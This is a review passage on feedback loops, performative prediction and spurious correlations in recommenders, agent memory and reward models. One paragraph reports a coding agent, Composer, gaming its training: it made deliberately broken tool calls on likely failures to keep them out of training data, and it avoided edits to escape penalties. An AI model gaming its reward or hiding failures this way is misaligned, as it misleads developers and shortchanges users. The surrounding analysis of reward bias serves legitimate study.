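Suppose a shop shows two equally good items 500 times each in one day. Customers click on either item 10% of the time on average, but by chance item A gets 55 clicks and item B gets 45. A gap of ten or more would occur about a third of the time. The shop ranks items by total clicks, so from the next day it shows A 800 times a day and B 200 times. At the same 10% click rate, A gains an average of 80 clicks a day and B gains 20. After four days of this ranking, the expected totals are 375 clicks for A and 125 for B.

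A now has three times as many clicks as B, though customers like them equally. Dividing clicks by views would correct this, giving rates of 10.1% for A and 9.6% for B. But if the shop had given A all the later views, B's rate would have stayed at 9%, with no new data to change it.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a review, notes that feedback loops can also be useful because they can bring a high-quality item to more people, but that it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because of the system.

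*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with known true preferences and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. If two users have each chosen ten items and share five, the overlap is 5 out of 15 different items, or one third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the paper compared each result with that of a recommender that knew everyone's preferences.

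After a single round of training, the overlap in users' choices rose slightly above this ideal and then fell back. With repeated retraining, it rose above the ideal for every recommender except a random one, without making users better off. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the overlap and made users better off.

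*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation based on real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. Individual users' choices became less varied over time with every recommender and in both datasets. Yet when users were compared with each other at the end of the simulation, those who followed recommendations more often could appear to make more varied choices.

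The recommenders may not be the only cause of the decline in variety. How often users followed them mainly affected the level of variety, not its decline. When the simulated users chose independently, 80% of their options also came from popular items and items they had chosen before, which could narrow their choices even without a recommender.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a short-video platform. Celebrities recorded videos urging people to go to bed, and the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 am for some users. Late-night use among these users rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

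The researchers think the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to collect evidence that these users liked them, just as the shop could not collect more data on item B without showing it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content. Random assignment makes it clear that the campaign increased use. The researchers' explanation is less certain, because the campaign may also have given people a new taste for such videos.

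### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Deploying a model with parameters θ therefore produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average error on that data:

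PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the error on record Z. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

A variation on one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose sports fans would watch a football video 70% of the time and other users 30%. Suppose also that the platform promotes the video more to users the model predicts are more likely to watch, so that each 10 percentage points of prediction above 50% raises actual viewing by 2 points, and each 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2.

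A model trained on the old log predicts a 70% viewing rate for fans, and using it raises their viewing to 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, which raises viewing to 74.8%. Repeated retraining settles at 75%, where prediction and behaviour agree, with an average squared error of 0.188. But a model that predicted 83% for fans and 17% for others would have an error of only 0.183, because it would push actual viewing to 77% and 23%, and rates further from 50% are easier to predict.

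Companies often respond to changing data by retraining frequently. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and the model doesn't change the data too much. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously.

However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable model, which retraining no longer changes, can be the worst one available. In a simple version of their example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, it produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and its loss is ½θ² − θz. For any given z, the best model is θ = z, so retraining moves θ from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.56, and on towards 0. Each new model is the best fit to the latest data, but its loss on the data it then produces is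 −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 towards 0, the worst possible value.

### Agents that learn from their own records

Logs can mislead an agent even if nobody retrains it. Many agents built on language models store records of earlier tasks, called trajectories, and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests whether spurious correlations in these records mislead agents.

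In one example, an agent does household chores in a simulator. When it has to heat something, it retrieves records that mention a microwave, and the right action is also to go to the microwave. It may then go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one. The type of task is a confounder that the log records. In other tests the confounder is unrecorded, such as a preference the user never stated.

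The way an agent selects records can also create a spurious correlation, known as collider bias. Suppose the agent stores a task only if the task succeeded or finished quickly. Every slow task in its memory is then a success, so slowness seems to help tasks succeed.

The table shows results for the memory system G-Memory on the household tasks. The last three columns show how often the agent followed each kind of spurious pattern.

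| Language model and memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded confounder | Unrecorded confounder | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, no memory | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.6, G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 4, G-Memory | 83.4% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 4, G-Memory with CAMEL | 91.0% | 22.9% | 38.3% | 15.8% |

Memory made the agents more accurate on ordinary tasks but also far more likely to follow a spurious pattern. The researchers built the tests to contain such patterns, so the rates measure how vulnerable the agents are, not how often they make these mistakes in normal use. A misleading record can also do lasting damage, because it remains available for later tasks and the actions it prompts become new records.

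CAMEL, the paper's remedy, represents each record as a list of numbers and subtracts the average of the records written in the same situation, which removes what they have in common. When the agent retrieves records, CAMEL also favours those whose relevance doesn't depend on differences between situations. CAMEL roughly halved two of the three rates and reduced the other by a third. But it could discard useful information, since the situation is sometimes a good reason for an action.

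Some companies quickly retrain their agents on recent interactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

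Composer also learned to avoid penalties. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which it called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor now counts broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

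Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report, but this is true only if someone notices the trick. Users' feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour, so code that works today but causes trouble in a month could still receive a high reward.

A single rate can mislead when read on its own. Cursor reports that a version of Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type, made 21% fewer suggestions after being trained on live use, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones.

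### What each remedy assumes

An example from web search shows how the main remedies differ. Suppose old and new websites are equally good, and users click on the first result 54% of the time and the second 27%. Each search shows one site of each kind, and the old ranker put the old site first 80% of the time. In the log, users therefore click on old sites 48.6% of the time and new sites 32.4%. A new model trained on this log could predict clicks from the position, the site's age, or both.

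| Remedy | Predicted clicks, old and new sites | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Delete position | 48.6% and 32.4% | No other input carries the effect of position |
| Delete position and age | 40.5% and 40.5% | Age has no real effect, and no other input reveals it |
| Fix position at first place when ranking | 54% and 54% | Training separated position from relevance |
| Adjust for position | 40.5% and 40.5% | The log records every confounder and contains both kinds of site in both places |
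| Randomise the order | 40.5% and 40.5% | The company can afford to show some users worse results |
| Penalise reliance on age | Closer together, depending on the penalty | The penalty removes the spurious link and leaves useful information |

Deleting position alone doesn't help, because the model then uses age instead. Deleting the spurious feature itself works better, but someone has to identify it and all its substitutes, such as wheezing, which can substitute for asthma.

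In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Self-supervised Recommendation*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2022) try to automate the search for spurious features. In their example, people with four or six years' experience click on full-time jobs and people with five or seven don't, which is unlikely to reflect a real preference. Their method sorts the log into groups of similar interactions and learns to ignore features whose relationship with clicks varies between groups. It can miss a spurious feature whose relationship with clicks is the same in every group, and it may discard a real cause whose effect varies.

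Setting a feature to a constant after training preserves what the model learned from the other features. In a two-tower search model, however, this fails if each result always appeared in the same position in the logs. Adjustment methods, including propensity weighting, require records of the confounders, and Facebook's 5,000 user features were not enough to remove the confounding.

Randomising what users see requires the least knowledge of what causes the outcome, so randomising a slice of traffic is the best check on the other remedies where a company can afford it. It may also recover some of its cost. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports live experiments on a short-video platform in which trying out less familiar videos enlarged the pool of content, and it links the larger pool to better long-term user experience. But randomising what users see doesn't correct for bias from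 who chooses to respond.

Penalties are useful when a company can't randomise and doesn't know the exact shortcut. But because training still optimises the model's score, the model may learn to rely on another spurious feature instead.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate this with a penalty on length. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning on the reward

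R − λ · (number of tokens) / 100,

where R is the score from a public reward model and tokens are words or parts of words. They used three values of λ (0, 4 and 8) and four training runs for each. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those at the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
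| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and reply length would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor trivia accuracy changed, so the penalty was the cause.

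Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift in training pressure from length to confidence. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and cutting expressions of doubt also makes a reply shorter. This is plausible, but accuracy may also have fallen because shorter replies left less room to work out an answer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only one small model and one reward model.

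Tests on existing replies can't rule out such a substitution. A developer may adjust a reward model until its scores no longer correlate with length on a test set. But training then produces different replies, in which length and confidence may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can give identical results on the test set, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in it.

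A published correction for length bias, tested on five reward models, reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one benchmark. But among replies to the same question, four of the models now favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On a mathematics benchmark, choosing replies by the corrected reward lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one model.

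Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works and found that none reports enough evidence to establish that it removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend training a model on the corrected reward, or using the reward to select the model's replies, and then measuring quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. Like Meta's checks, this test can miss a feature that nobody thought to measure.

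### Rewarding answers that fit the question

Instead of penalising unwanted features one by one, a developer can try to strengthen the feature that should matter. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, do this by testing how well a reply reveals the question it answers. A small model, the decoder, reads a numerical summary of the reply and tries to reconstruct the summary of the prompt. Its error is

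SAS = ‖reconstructed prompt − actual prompt‖²,

so a lower score means a closer fit. The decoder trains on 20,000 prompts with four replies each. Replies to the same prompt share its subject but differ in length and tone, which encourages the decoder to ignore style. Including SAS in training in effect changes the reward from r to r − k · SAS, where k sets the strength of the correction. If two replies have the same ordinary reward but SAS values of 0.2 and 0.5, the first gets the higher score by 0.3k.

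When the researchers rewrote people's preferred replies in a different style, the decoder chose the original 87.7% of the time. Using its score in training raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test, from 83.22% to 86.83%. But the decoder's accuracy in separating preferred replies from rejected ones was near 50%, about chance. It measures whether a reply fits the prompt, and a wrong answer can also fit.

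The method's proof assumes that unwanted features are independent of the prompt. This assumption is reasonable for a habit of writing long replies, but flattery often depends on what the user has just claimed. A reply that repeats and praises a false belief may make the prompt easy to infer. The method also has trouble with refusals, which can look off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the correction off when the preferred reply fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

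RewardBench consists of existing replies, so the gain there can't rule out that the reward model replaced one shortcut with another. Lu and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among several new replies and reported better results with shorter text. That is stronger evidence, but a full test would also check whether the chosen replies had become more confident or more flattering.

### When to keep a non-causal feature

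Removing a spurious feature can make a forecast worse. In the shop whose advert had no effect, the accountant has to use the logged rates to forecast sales, because the causal rate of 5.5% would predict 55 sales in each group instead of 82 and 28. The same conclusion follows from Perdomo and colleagues' framework, in which the ordinary model that best fits the data is also optimal if its predictions don't influence the data.

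The more a remedy lowers performance while a spurious link holds, the more likely the link must be to disappear for the remedy to be worthwhile. In the test with artificial clicks on KuaiRand data, penalising information about the user lowered the ranking score by 0.0031 while the link held and raised it by 0.0298 when the link disappeared. If a given change in score matters equally in both cases, the penalty is worthwhile once the chance of the link disappearing exceeds about 9%. A company that monitors the link and can retrain quickly could accept a higher risk, but a hospital that would discover the change only through missed cases could not.

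The other condition is that nobody acts on the prediction in a way that changes the outcome. A company can violate this condition without changing the model, for instance if the marketing department starts using the accountant's forecast to set its budget.
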